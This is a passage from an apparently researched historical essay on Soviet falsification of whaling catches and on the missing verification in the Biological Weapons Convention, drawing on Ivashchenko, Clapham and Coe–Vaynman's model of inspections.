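Soviet scientists saw early on that the targets would lead to illegal catches. In 1956 a biologist named Klumov wrote in a secret report that the next year's plan for the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, assumed a catch of about 2,000 whales. In most earlier years whalers there had caught fewer than 1,000 sperm whales of full value. He warned that the plan would force whalers to take undersized ones. In the early 1960s officials at a whaling meeting in Moscow heard that 60 per cent of the Soviet Antarctic fleets' catch broke the rules.

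The fullest evidence comes from the state inspectors aboard the *Dalniy Vostok*, who wrote secret reports at the end of each season. In 1966 they counted 4,391 illegal whales out of 6,006, or 73 per cent, and the fleet still missed its target. They said they had allowed every violation because catching only legal whales could not guarantee that the fleet would meet the target.

In 1967 Moscow wanted more baleen whales to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution. The fleet missed its August target, but in early September a scout vessel found a group of right whales, a protected species, off Sakhalin Island. The catchers killed the whole group, 126 whales, in about a week, and the fleet beat its September output target by 69 per cent. The next month it killed mostly illegal sperm whales, including many calves and nursing mothers, and exceeded its plan by a record margin.

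Over the whole 1967 season, illegal whales made up 68 per cent of the catch by number and 49 per cent by weight. The inspectors wrote that the fleet could not have met its yearly target if it had followed the rules. If the 121 per cent result was also measured by weight, legal whales alone would have filled only about 62 per cent of the plan.

In 1968 the inspectors tried to enforce the rules by forbidding the fleet to hunt undersized sperm whales. The fleet found few larger ones, and its managers repeatedly asked Moscow what to do. Sergei Studenetskiy, a deputy fisheries minister, replied with a coded telegram suggesting that inspectors and captains work together to do whatever was needed for the "unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". By 23 May the fleet had reached new grounds and begun killing undersized whales on a large scale.

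Later that season two more telegrams arrived together. In one, Vladimir Kamentsev, the first deputy minister, wrote that catching illegal whales was unacceptable. In the other, two officials suggested adding 12,000 tons to the fleet's target. Kamentsev's message was so blunt that the inspectors gave the captains and harpooners their strictest warnings. Up to 40 per cent of the sperm whales in the groups the fleet met were nursing females, and when the captains tried to avoid them, the fleet caught nothing for three days. In October and November it moved to the sperm whales' main breeding area, where reprimands and fines failed to stop the killing.

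Nobody has established why some officials occasionally insisted on the rules. They may have wanted a written objection on file, but Kamentsev's order had a real effect for a few days, and he later became minister, so his position did him no lasting harm. In the cases Ivashchenko and Clapham examined, the ministry always put the target first in the end. The three days without a catch show that by 1968 the fleet could hardly have followed the rules and kept working. The inspectors wrote that the North Pacific was so depleted that it was pointless to talk about hunting legal whales.

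### Inspectors on the ministry's payroll

The ministry that ran Soviet whaling also appointed the national inspectors that the convention required. An inspector did not take orders from the captain, but the ministry paid them both, and the inspector received every kind of bonus, including some that the ship's scientists did not get. If he had stopped the illegal catch in 1967, he would have lost his bonus along with everyone else's and then lived for months on a ship full of people who blamed him for it.

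The ministry also gave the inspectors conflicting duties. Inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* began their 1967 report by describing their main task as helping the fleet fulfil the plan and reducing violations of the whaling rules.

Some inspectors did object. In September 1968 one cabled Moscow that the *Vladivostok*, another North Pacific fleet, was killing bowhead whales in the Sea of Okhotsk, and asked the ministry to order the captain out of the area. Bowheads were a protected species that nineteenth-century whalers had nearly wiped out. The captain hunted for another two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop, and by then the fleet had killed 127 bowheads.

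The fines were too small to matter. The inspectors' report on the *Vladivostok* lists 869 illegal whales that season but only 91 fines. These were imposed on 21 people and totalled 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles each. In one fleet in 1964, average yearly pay before bonuses was 3,600 roubles, so a 25 per cent bonus was worth about 900. On the *Dalniy Vostok* in 1967, inspectors issued fines or warnings for 618 whales, but the fines totalled 780 roubles, little more than a rouble a whale. The fleet killed 132 right whales that year, and the inspectors issued a penalty or warning for one of them.

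Inspectors were stricter about the accuracy of the secret records. Early in the 1967 season, before inspectors boarded the *Dalniy Vostok*, its managers had been recording several undersized whales as a smaller number of legal ones. The inspectors told them to stop, and they did. The inspectors' colleagues helped prepare false figures for the Commission, so the objection was apparently to misleading the ministry.

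Japan's record suggests that this kind of cheating did not require a planned economy. A Japanese scientist and a former whaling station manager published evidence that coastal stations had routinely falsified the lengths and sexes of sperm whales and the numbers of Bryde's whales. At sea, Japanese catchers earned more for large whales than for small ones. According to one account, they killed several in a day and delivered only the largest, which would have left several hundred whales per fleet out of the statistics. The known Japanese violations were much smaller than the Soviet ones, and Ivashchenko and colleagues found no evidence that the Japanese government had planned them. But like the Soviet Union, Japan relied on its own inspectors and rewarded its whalers for larger whales.

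### The true records and the cleaned ones

Soviet fleets kept detailed records of the whales they killed. Each whale had a form called a "whale passport". The catcher's crew filled in the front with the species, the harpooner's name, the time the chase began and the position of the kill. On the factory ship, a scientist usually completed the back with the whale's sex, length, blubber thickness and stomach contents, and any milk or foetus. A seaman on deck also entered the whale in a journal, and the scientists kept their own. These records were mostly accurate, because no foreigner could see them and the ministry needed real data for research and planning.

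During the season the inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling, who plotted the daily catches on a map, "cleaned" the data every day or every week. They made several kinds of change:

- They deleted protected whales or replaced them with legal species such as fin, sei or minke whales.
- They removed calves, nursing females and whales far below the minimum length.
- They added half a metre or a metre to a whale that was slightly too short. This raised its calculated weight, so they sometimes shortened larger whales to compensate.
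- They removed whales killed in closed areas or outside the season.

Soviet whaling fleets left a few infractions in their falsified catch reports so that the reports would look honest. In 1964 they killed 200 right whales in the North Pacific but reported only one, which they said was killed by mistake.

At the end of the season, the inspector and the engineer went through the data again, sometimes with the fleet's scientists, and sent the result to Moscow. The ministry reconciled the fleets' returns before submitting them to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist and former inspector, remembered fleets sometimes sending false figures directly to the Bureau, but other witnesses disagreed. It seems more likely that the ministry submitted the figures, because only the ministry could make sure that the combined total stayed within the limit.

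The fleets had to account for their products, so they used legal species as cover. A ship that landed the meat and oil of a right whale had to report some other whale that could have supplied them. This explains why the Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it caught. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested another motive, that inflated returns would have used up the shared Antarctic limit early, sending the other fleets home and leaving only the Soviet ships. Ivashchenko and Clapham made a quick check and found too little over-reporting for this to work. Over forty years, the excess fin whales reported in the Antarctic came to fewer than 4,000 Blue Whale Units, about a quarter of one season's limit in the 1940s.

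Some officials also falsified figures that foreigners would never see. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013), compared the secret reports on the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1967 season. The scientists and inspectors recorded 36 humpbacks, 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales. The managers' production report gave 267 humpbacks and left out the other three species. The Soviet Union told the Bureau that it had caught no humpbacks in the North Pacific that year.

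The inspectors mentioned in their 1967 report that staff were recording one right whale as two humpbacks. The managers could not have been trying to make the catch look legal, because the Commission had protected North Pacific humpbacks since 1966. It is unclear why anyone would do this in a secret document, though the managers may have wanted the species and weights to match the products in the hold. The ministry was receiving conflicting accounts of the same voyage.

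The state treated all the true records as secret, including doctoral dissertations that used whaling data. The rules required the research institutes to destroy the passports, usually by burning, after a few months of analysis. Tormosov thought this was wasteful and secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering fifteen years of one fleet's catches. Researchers later used them to reconstruct the Antarctic figures.

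Crew members on shore leave abroad went out in groups of three or four that had to include a party member or an officer. On the voyage home, their superiors told them how to answer questions about the catch. Anyone who behaved badly in a foreign port could lose the document that allowed them to work at sea.

Scientists could object only in secret. Alfred Berzin, a whale biologist who ran the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, condemned the illegal whaling in reports and at meetings. His posthumous memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (Berzin 2008), says that officials stamped all these documents "secret". Berzin also advised the regional censor's office on whaling and did his best to prevent leaks, because he had promised to keep the secret and believed this served the state.

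In 1965 the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* exposed Alexei Solyanik, the most celebrated Soviet whaling captain, for treating his crew tyrannically, but it did not mention the whales he had caught illegally.

Falsification continued on a smaller scale after 1972, when international observers boarded the fleets. The observers on Soviet ships were Japanese, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Crews on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed three minke whales and recorded two larger ones, which was easier than finding whales big enough to satisfy the weight table. They called the unrecorded animals "green whales". They also recorded "air whales", which did not exist, to fill a quota for an area or to explain the quantity of products.

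Officers sometimes invited the observer to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew cut up an illegal whale. The cutting took about half an hour, and the catcher could radio ahead a warning. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*.

### Reported and actual catches

The table shows the main figures from Ivashchenko and Clapham. The Antarctic figures cover 1946 to 1986, and the North Pacific figures cover 1948 to 1979. A minus sign means the Soviet Union reported more whales than it caught.

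| Ocean and species | Reported | Actual | Missing from the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antarctic, all species** | 185,768 | 338,336 | 152,568 |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 46,011 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 41,313 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 32,826 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 26,326 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 9,384 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 | 3,364 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | −7,971 |
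| **North Pacific, all species** | 169,615 | 194,177 | 24,562 |
| Sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 | 25,175 |
| Humpback | 4,680 | 7,334 | 2,654 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 | 670 |
| Bowhead | 0 | 145 | 145 |
| Sei | 11,363 | 7,698 | −3,665 |

The fleets hid 45 per cent of their Antarctic catch and about 13 per cent of their North Pacific catch, or a third overall. Intensive whaling in the North Pacific lasted for less time and involved fewer fleets. The main target there was the sperm whale, which whalers could legally catch, so officials often reported the whale but falsified its length or sex.

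Published totals differ slightly. The two oceans in the table add up to 532,513 whales, but Ivashchenko and Clapham put the total at 534,119. The totals differ because no true sperm whale records survive for some North Pacific fleets in a few years. Ivashchenko and colleagues' 2013 study gives a catch of at least 190,183 whales in that ocean, or 195,783 with an estimate for the missing records. Adding the larger number to the Antarctic catch gives 534,119, while the table includes a smaller allowance for the missing whales. Some texts also give the reported Antarctic total as 185,778, ten more than the table. These differences are small compared with the gap of almost 180,000 between the true and reported catches.

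The gap between actual and reported catches understates the illegal killing, because whales that officials invented cancel out some of the whales they hid. Counting only the species that the Soviet Union under-reported in each ocean, about 190,000 whales are missing from the reports, while roughly 13,000 reported whales were fictitious. The 190,000 figure is still too low because it leaves out illegally killed whales that were reported with a false length or sex.

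The Soviet Union's hidden catch also put it far over its share of the Antarctic limit. In 1961–62 it reported 18.5 per cent of the whales killed there but actually took 28 per cent. For the next season the whaling nations had agreed on a Soviet share of 20 per cent, but it took almost 34 per cent of the total in Blue Whale Units.

In 1966–67 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone took 1,018 units, nearly all of the 1,067 that the agreement allowed three Soviet fleets combined. From 1968 to 1972 the Soviet quota was below 1,000 units a season, but the fleets took between 2,134 and 2,674. They also killed thousands of sperm whales each season, outside the quota.

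### Damage to the whales and to the Commission's decisions

Legal whaling had already done great damage. Every whaling nation knew before the Second World War that blue and humpback whales were scarce, and the Commission then set its catch limits too high. In some populations, though, the Soviet catch was clearly the decisive cause of decline.

Humpbacks were the worst case in the southern hemisphere. In 1952 the Commission, which allowed a catch of 1,250 Antarctic humpbacks, cut the season to three days. In early 1958 the *Slava* killed 1,500 in less than a month. Soviet scientists wrote that only the crew's ability to process the whales limited that season's catch. In the two seasons from 1959 to 1961, the *Slava* and the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed about 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand.

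Many of the humpbacks the fleets killed in this period were very young. In January 1962 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* took 373 humpbacks, and 42 of them, almost all calves, were no more than eight metres long. The scientists aboard concluded that three humpback stocks were "almost completely wiped out", but they thought it unfair to blame the whalers, who could not have met the target otherwise.

These populations also supported whaling stations on the Australian and New Zealand coasts. The stations had to close because too few whales were left, partly as a result of the unreported Soviet catch. A study published in 2012, about fifty years after the collapse, found that humpback numbers around the Pacific islands of Oceania were still fairly low and not recovering as expected.

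The fleets also hunted on their way to the Antarctic. In November 1966, catcher boats from the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed 238 humpbacks in ten days in the Arabian Sea. *A Whale of a Deception* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2009) describes a two-week Soviet sweep of those waters, from Oman to the Gulf of Kutch off India, in which almost every catch was illegal.

North Pacific right whales were few to begin with, and American whalers had heavily depleted them in the nineteenth century. They were just starting to recover when Soviet fleets killed 529 in the eastern North Pacific, mostly in 1963 and 1964. Most of the whales killed in those two years were large, mature animals that could have rebuilt the population. An estimate published in 2011 put the eastern population at about 30. The western population, which feeds in the Sea of Okhotsk, probably numbered in the hundreds. The effect on other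 species was less severe, or researchers have not fully measured it.

The false returns also did harm by misinforming the Commission. To judge how far a population has fallen, scientists need to know how many whales were caught, and the Soviet figures distorted that record for decades. Correcting the record was a main purpose of the North Pacific study.

The clearest example of a decision based on false data concerns sperm whales. Males grow much larger than females, so the minimum catch length protected most females. The Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized females and reported them as males. In 1970 and 1971 they caught 9,011 females and 5,725 males in the North Pacific, but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males. The reported total was fewer than 700 whales too low, but a catch that was 61 per cent female appeared to be 87 per cent male.

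The Commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so in 1972 it lowered the minimum length to 30 feet to make them take more of the smaller females instead. Ivashchenko and Clapham give the old limit as 38 feet and the North Pacific study gives it as 35, perhaps because the rules had at one time set 38 feet for factory ships and 35 for land stations. The females were in fact already severely depleted, and the new limit made it legal to kill many of the animals that the Soviet fleets had been taking illegally.

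## Why neither treaty had outside inspectors

The false sperm whale returns misled the Commission because nobody outside the Soviet government could compare them with the whales on deck. In 1954 Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the first observers did not sail until 1972. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors.

### Eighteen years of talks about observers

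In their secret report on the 1961–62 season, Soviet whaling scientists aboard the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* expected all whaling fleets to come under international control very soon. They concluded that observers would end the illegal catch, which made up 60 per cent of the Soviet Antarctic catch. Humpbacks would disappear from the catch, leaving mostly sei and sperm whales with some fin and blue. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone had killed 5,046 whales that season, including 2,176 humpbacks.

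The planners made no allowance for this. The other industry reports Ivashchenko and Clapham consulted discuss future catches and rising targets but do not mention observers. With honest observers aboard, the fleets would have missed their targets by a wide margin, so the Soviet delegation to the Commission had a strong reason to delay. The table lists the positions it took.

| Date | Soviet position | What happened |
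|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | A scheme would be worthless while any Antarctic whaling nation was outside the convention | The Soviet Union stayed away from the talks |
| Before mid-1962 | Observers on Soviet ships must come from communist countries | The demand became a further obstacle to agreement |
| 1962–63 | No useful talks until all five Antarctic whaling nations ratified their 1962 deal on catch shares | Ratification took another year |
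| 1964 | The five must first revise the shares | Japan refused to discuss shares until the others accepted the observer rules and a catch limit |
| 1965 | The scheme must also cover land stations that caught Antarctic whales, and the shares must change | The talks ended without a solution |
| 1967 | One scheme must cover both fleets and land stations | The other delegations wanted two, and the Commission postponed the matter |

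Some of these demands were reasonable. Norway and the Netherlands had left the convention, and a scheme without land stations would have left part of the catch unwatched. Ivashchenko and Clapham think the Soviet delegates probably wanted only more delay, not a larger share, though they are not certain. Later events support them. In 1966 the Soviet share rose from 20 to 30.5 per cent, but the Soviet delegation still did not accept observers on the terms the others proposed.

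Other countries wasted time too. Norway's proposal did not reach the official agenda until 1957, for procedural reasons. Norway, Japan, Britain and the Netherlands then argued for three years over how to divide the 80 per cent of the catch that the Soviet Union had not claimed. At one point the talks stalled because the Dutch wanted a bonus of 90 units and the others offered 80. The Dutch finally received 900 units, although their fleet had caught only 615 the season before. Norwegian whalers suspected the Japanese of taking undersized whales. If they were right, that would help explain why Japan also resisted observers.

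The five governments signed an observer agreement in London on 28 October 1963. It could take effect only after all five had accepted it, and it was due to expire along with the 1962 deal on catch shares. It lapsed after the 1965–66 season without taking effect. In 1964–65, a season it might have covered, the four Soviet Antarctic fleets killed 1,018 blue whales, 4,489 humpbacks and 350 right whales, all protected by then. The Commission started again with a new working group in 1966. It wrote the new scheme as an amendment to the Schedule, which required a lengthy procedure, and accepted it in 1971.

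### Two fleets watching each other

The abandoned agreement would have been harder to evade than the scheme that replaced it. Under the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*, each government with an Antarctic fleet could nominate one of its nationals for every foreign fleet. The Commission would put one observer on each fleet, and governments could then send their remaining nominees to fleets they chose. Norway could have had a Norwegian on every Soviet factory ship, perhaps alongside a Japanese or British observer.

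The observers would have ranked as senior officers and taken instructions only from the Commission. They could have examined all the catch records and checked the species, sex and length of each whale. But they could not have interfered with the hunt, and they would have had to show their reports to the ship's master and the senior national inspector, who could attach comments. The crew would therefore have learned what an observer had noticed.

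Under the scheme that began in 1972, Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. This gave neither side much reason to be strict. Japan was buying whale meat from the Soviet fleets at sea, so a Japanese observer who reported illegal catches would have threatened his own country's supply. Japan also had violations to hide. Alexey Yablokov, a Russian biologist who later helped to expose the Soviet catches, told the British scientist Sidney Holt that Soviet officials knew of large-scale falsification by Japanese fleets. Each government could have answered an embarrassing report with one of its own, which was enough to discourage reporting without a secret bargain.

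Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that Japanese observers knew of at least some of the illegal catches after 1972 and were complicit in them. A lone observer would have missed some whales anyway, because crews on the factory ships worked in shifts and cut up whales while he slept.

Even so, the observer scheme ended the mass killing. A shortage of whales alone cannot explain the sudden change, because the Soviet Antarctic fleets had taken 2,134 Blue Whale Units and 11,221 sperm whales in 1971–72, the last season without observers. An observer could miss or ignore three small minke whales, but would have found it much harder to overlook several thousand protected whales.

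Members also had no way to report one another's violations, and whaling countries strongly resisted creating one. Japan once gave the Commission documents proving illegal catches by the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. But that fleet operated outside the Commission, so Japan was not accusing a member government.

### How the weapons treaty lost its checks

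Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together until Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it worked out the final wording with the United States. That wording left out Britain's provisions for on-site checks and its ban on research.

Leitenberg does not explain why Washington agreed to a treaty without outside inspectors. The most likely reason is that the United States gave up almost nothing by signing. It had already ended its own programme and was destroying its stocks when the two powers settled the text. Even an unverified Soviet promise to do the same would have looked like a gain. Nixon's government was giving up these weapons whatever others did, so it presumably did not think them very valuable.

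Washington also had reason to expect that a demand for inspectors would fail. In early 1963 it had negotiated with Moscow over a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They needed inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests and banned only those they could detect without inspectors. In 1971 negotiators left research out of the biological weapons treaty, since it would have been the hardest activity to check, but they still banned development, production and stockpiling, which they also had no means of checking.

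The United States had also weakened its bargaining position by ending its own programme first, because it could no longer offer to do so in return for Soviet consent to inspections. If it had insisted on inspections anyway, the Soviet leadership, which was about to expand its programme, would probably have refused, and there might have been no treaty. Other governments could not then have accused the Soviet Union of breaking one.

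### The talks that failed in 2001 and the AI proposal

From 1995 the treaty's members tried to add the missing checks by negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Companies did not want visitors to learn valuable production methods. Governments feared exposing gaps in their defences against germ attack. Some developing countries wanted Western governments to relax limits on selling biological equipment.

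Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still have no agreed way to check one another. They can voluntarily exchange annual declarations about relevant facilities and activities. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 governments submitted declarations in the 2025 reporting round, and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Draft reports at its seventh session, in December 2025, recommended a new group on compliance and verification, and members scheduled four meetings for 2026. In August 2026, Daley wrote that the treaty still had no standing system for verifying compliance.

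In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". His government has published few details. The Georgetown Security Studies Review article suggests starting with a voluntary one-year trial in which software would compare the declarations with public records such as budgets, patents and scientific papers. The software might flag a sudden rise in purchases associated with dangerous pathogens, or a laboratory that had stopped publishing. Human analysts would review the results, and governments could then question one another under Article V.

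Such a system could make better use of the information governments already provide, but much of that information would still be self-reported. In the Soviet case, software would have had a false declaration and very few purchasing records to compare it with. It might have detected that some scientists had stopped publishing. Georgetown Security Studies Review makes the related criticism that the system would tend to flag open countries with plentiful data and miss countries that disclose little. A government could also give the system false information.

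### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments refuse inspectors because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack it. Inspectors at a military base might find no banned weapons but learn where its defences are weak. If a state limits access to protect such secrets, the other side may learn too little to be sure the state is complying.

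They express this in a model with two states. One can arm in secret, and the other can respond with war, an arms race or some other costly measure. Suppose first that no inspectors are allowed, so the second state relies on spies and satellites. The first state will keep the agreement only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
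- τ is the chance that the other state detects the work when it has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the agreement saves the two states together, compared with having no agreement.
- W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon, and V is what it would get if the agreement collapsed.
- k is the cost of the secret work.
- δ, a number below 1, reduces the value of anything that comes in the next period.

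The left side is the most that a cheating state could lose if it were caught, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating minus the cost. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating riskier, but they may also strengthen the inspecting state in a conflict and weaken the inspected one. If they shift the balance far enough, the inspecting state gains more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Coe and Vaynman conclude that in some circumstances no amount of inspection can satisfy both states.

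They test the argument on the efforts to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had no banned weapons left to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. In the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

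Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to dual-use technology. They argue that inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The more widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, the more this access reveals that has nothing to do with the agreement. Daley compares missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets.

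### How well the theory fits the two treaties

The theory fits the failure of 2001 well, since companies and biodefence laboratories had lawful secrets that inspectors might have learned. It explains less about 1971, because the Soviet Union then had an offensive programme to hide, whatever lawful secrets it was also protecting. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is refusing inspectors to protect lawful secrets or to hide a violation. The spread of biology through civilian industry therefore gave the Soviet Union a believable excuse for having no inspectors, as well as a cover story for its factories.

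The model helps explain why the treaty failed to restrain the Soviet Union. In the model, a country that cheats risks losing the other side's restraint, but the United States was unlikely to restart its programme. The Soviet Union therefore had little to lose if it was caught, which makes the left side of the inequality small. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone learns immediately when secret work succeeds. The Soviet Union tested and stockpiled its weapons in secret, so its risk was even smaller.

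In 1986 the Politburo planned to destroy the stockpiles before foreign visitors came but keep the research. This suggests that regular inspections might have forced even the Soviet Union to give up its ready weapons, while leaving much of its ability to make new ones.

Whaling does not fit the theory, under which the whaling nations should have agreed on inspections fairly easily. A factory ship was built to process whales, and a trained observer could tell a humpback from a fin whale. Foreign observers might have learned the best hunting grounds or seen how Soviet crews lived, but they would have found few military secrets. Ishkov's demand for communist observers may have reflected ordinary Cold War distrust of Westerners, although friendly observers would also have been more likely to ignore illegal catches.

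The theory leaves out the possibility that inspecting states may not want to find violations. In the model, one state wants to catch the other, and Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm and be monitored. In the Commission, every nation that demanded observers would have had to accept them on its own ships. Japan was cheating on a smaller scale and wanted Soviet whale meat. Australia and New Zealand had a stronger reason to want the truth, because Soviet whalers were destroying the humpback stocks that their coastal stations depended on. But neither had a factory fleet in the Antarctic, so neither could have nominated an observer under the 1963 agreement.

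The model also assumes that a state will reject an agreement it expects the other side to break. But the whaling nations accepted weak checks for years, partly because having no common limit, as in 1959–60, was worse for them.

An honest whaling nation had much less to fear from inspection than an honest vaccine company, so a long refusal to accept observers on whaling ships was better evidence of cheating than a refusal to open a laboratory. The amount of cheating still could not be inferred from the refusal, because Japan also resisted observers and its known violations were far smaller than the Soviet ones.

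## Which signs were noticed and what finally exposed the cheating

People outside the Soviet Union noticed most of the many signs of cheating, including the long Soviet refusal to accept observers. In both cases these signs were clues rather than proof, because a sensible person could still believe an innocent explanation for each one. Inspectors supplied none of the proof, which came from people who had worked inside the programmes and from surviving records.

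### Whaling ships in the wrong place

In the early 1950s other whalers saw Soviet ships killing whales outside the season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to persuade Commission members to boycott a meeting in Moscow, but they went anyway. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that the Soviet fleets were hiding few whales at that time, so some of the suspicion may have been ordinary Cold War distrust.

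The sightings continued as the fleets grew. Sidney Holt remembered many comments, in committee and in the corridors, about Soviet factory ships working before the season opened, after it closed, or in temperate waters where they should not have been. Few of these comments reached the Commission's final reports. The Soviets said the fleets stopped in the tropics to train harpooners, which was believable because new harpooners need practice.

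It was also odd that the Soviet Union was adding factory ships when other whalers were talking about scaling back. According to *The Vanishing* (Homans, 2013), observers noticed that Soviet factory ships sometimes had twice as many catcher boats as their rivals, and that the catchers swept the sea in a line like a naval blockade. Outsiders could attribute the extra ships to a planned economy that did not need to make a profit.

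In 1959 the Japanese whale scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki disagreed with the view that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to unregulated Soviet whalers. He believed the Soviet Union would not deplete a stock that its own industry depended on. That would have been sound reasoning about an owner who planned decades ahead, but Alexander Ishkov, the fisheries minister, had a shorter horizon. Clapham and Ivashchenko (2009) recount that Yuri Mikhalev, a biologist on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, warned Ishkov that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren. Ishkov answered that Mikhalev's grandchildren could not remove him from his job as minister.

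Norwegian whalers came closest to the truth. In 1960, whaling companies and officials in Norway met to discuss terms for rejoining the convention. Some accused the Soviet delegates of voting for strict limits only to restrict their competitors, while breaking the convention themselves. This would explain why the Soviet delegation had supported cutting the Antarctic limit to 14,500 Blue Whale Units in the mid-1950s. The delegation had professed surprise when seven countries objected.

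However, a government that cared about whales would have voted the same way, and so would an honest government with only one Antarctic fleet, because it would have lost little from a lower limit. Once the limits began to restrict its catch, the Soviet Union started objecting to almost every cut. It had agreed to take 3,000 units a season around 1960, but a fifth of the 1965–66 limit of 4,500 was only 900, or 225 for each of its four Antarctic fleets. These objections also fitted the Norwegian theory, but Japan, which had invested heavily in ships too, was objecting as well.

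### Humpbacks and two steel tags

The clearest contemporary clue was the collapse of the humpbacks that fed south of Australia. In 1963 the Commission noted a very sharp rise in their death rate, using work by Holt and two other independent scientists, known as the Committee of Three. Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist and the leading authority on humpbacks, investigated the cause in a paper published in 1965. His argument rests on a simple sum:

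deaths in a year = natural deaths + reported catch + unreported catch.

Chittleborough estimated the total death rate of humpbacks from his own data and found that the known catches could not account for it. A long-lived animal's natural death rate does not usually jump within a few years. After considering other possibilities, he concluded that someone was killing large numbers of humpbacks illegally.

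He also had physical evidence. Scientists studied whale movements by firing numbered steel cylinders, called Discovery tags, into living whales. Whalers who found a tag in a carcass were supposed to return it and say where they had killed the whale. In 1962 the Soviet Union returned a batch of tags and reported that number 15898 came from a sperm whale and number 21815 from a fin whale. The Commission's records showed that both tags had gone into humpbacks.

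Chittleborough cited the tags as evidence of unreported catches, though he did not name the country. Others assumed a clerk had miscopied the numbers, which was quite possible with only two tags. His argument from the death rate was much harder to dismiss, but it did not show who was responsible. The two clues were stronger together, because the tags linked the missing humpbacks to Soviet ships.

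The fleets normally took care to avoid such slips. The first whale Mikhalev examined was a Bryde's whale, killed in the Gulf of Aden on the way south. The senior biologist recorded it as a sei whale because the KGB officer on board had told him to. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, so a true entry would have shown that the fleet was hunting where it should not.

The damage still puzzled scientists three decades later. In 1991 Scott Baker went to New Zealand's Cook Strait to study migrating humpbacks, but local people told him they had not seen one for thirty years. He had expected to find some because humpbacks that fed in the same Antarctic waters were recovering off Australia. Science (2009) reports that Clapham and his colleagues solved the puzzle by matching the true Soviet catches to particular feeding areas. The population that had once migrated through the strait then numbered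 3,000 to 5,000, about a fifth to a quarter of its original size.

### Catch figures that fitted no pattern

The Committee of Three also had statistical evidence of cheating. As whales become scarce, a catcher boat kills fewer per day's work (the catch per unit of effort), and the average whale gets smaller because whalers have already taken the big ones. Both measures fell steadily in the other countries' returns, but Holt described the Soviet figures as "all over the place". The other countries' returns also contained oddities, but the committee could explain them.

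The committee set aside most of the Soviet data and used the rest to estimate how many whales were left. This was reasonable, but it meant that nobody investigated the strangest figures. At one Commission meeting, the whaling captain Alexei Solyanik told Holt that the committee "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data. The remark can be read as almost a confession now that we know what Solyanik's fleets were doing, but at the time Holt could have taken it as a comment on poor bookkeeping.

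Holt told Homans that in the 1960s it never occurred to him and his colleagues that the Soviet Union was falsifying its catch statistics. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the Commission knew the Soviet fleets were whaling illegally. Both may be right, since someone could believe that Soviet ships poached out of season without suspecting that officials had invented much of the country's reported catch. Even people who had long been suspicious were amazed by the true total.

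In 1964 the Commission's scientists also complained that far too many whales, especially sperm whales, were reported at or just above the minimum length. A year later the Commission said it had "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the sperm whale rule on a large scale, but its report did not name a country. Honest misjudgement at sea could explain some short whales, but not so many measurements just above the limit.

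Different people held these clues, and no one was responsible for combining them. The effect of combining clues follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds of cheating after a clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if cheating ÷ chance of the clue if honest).

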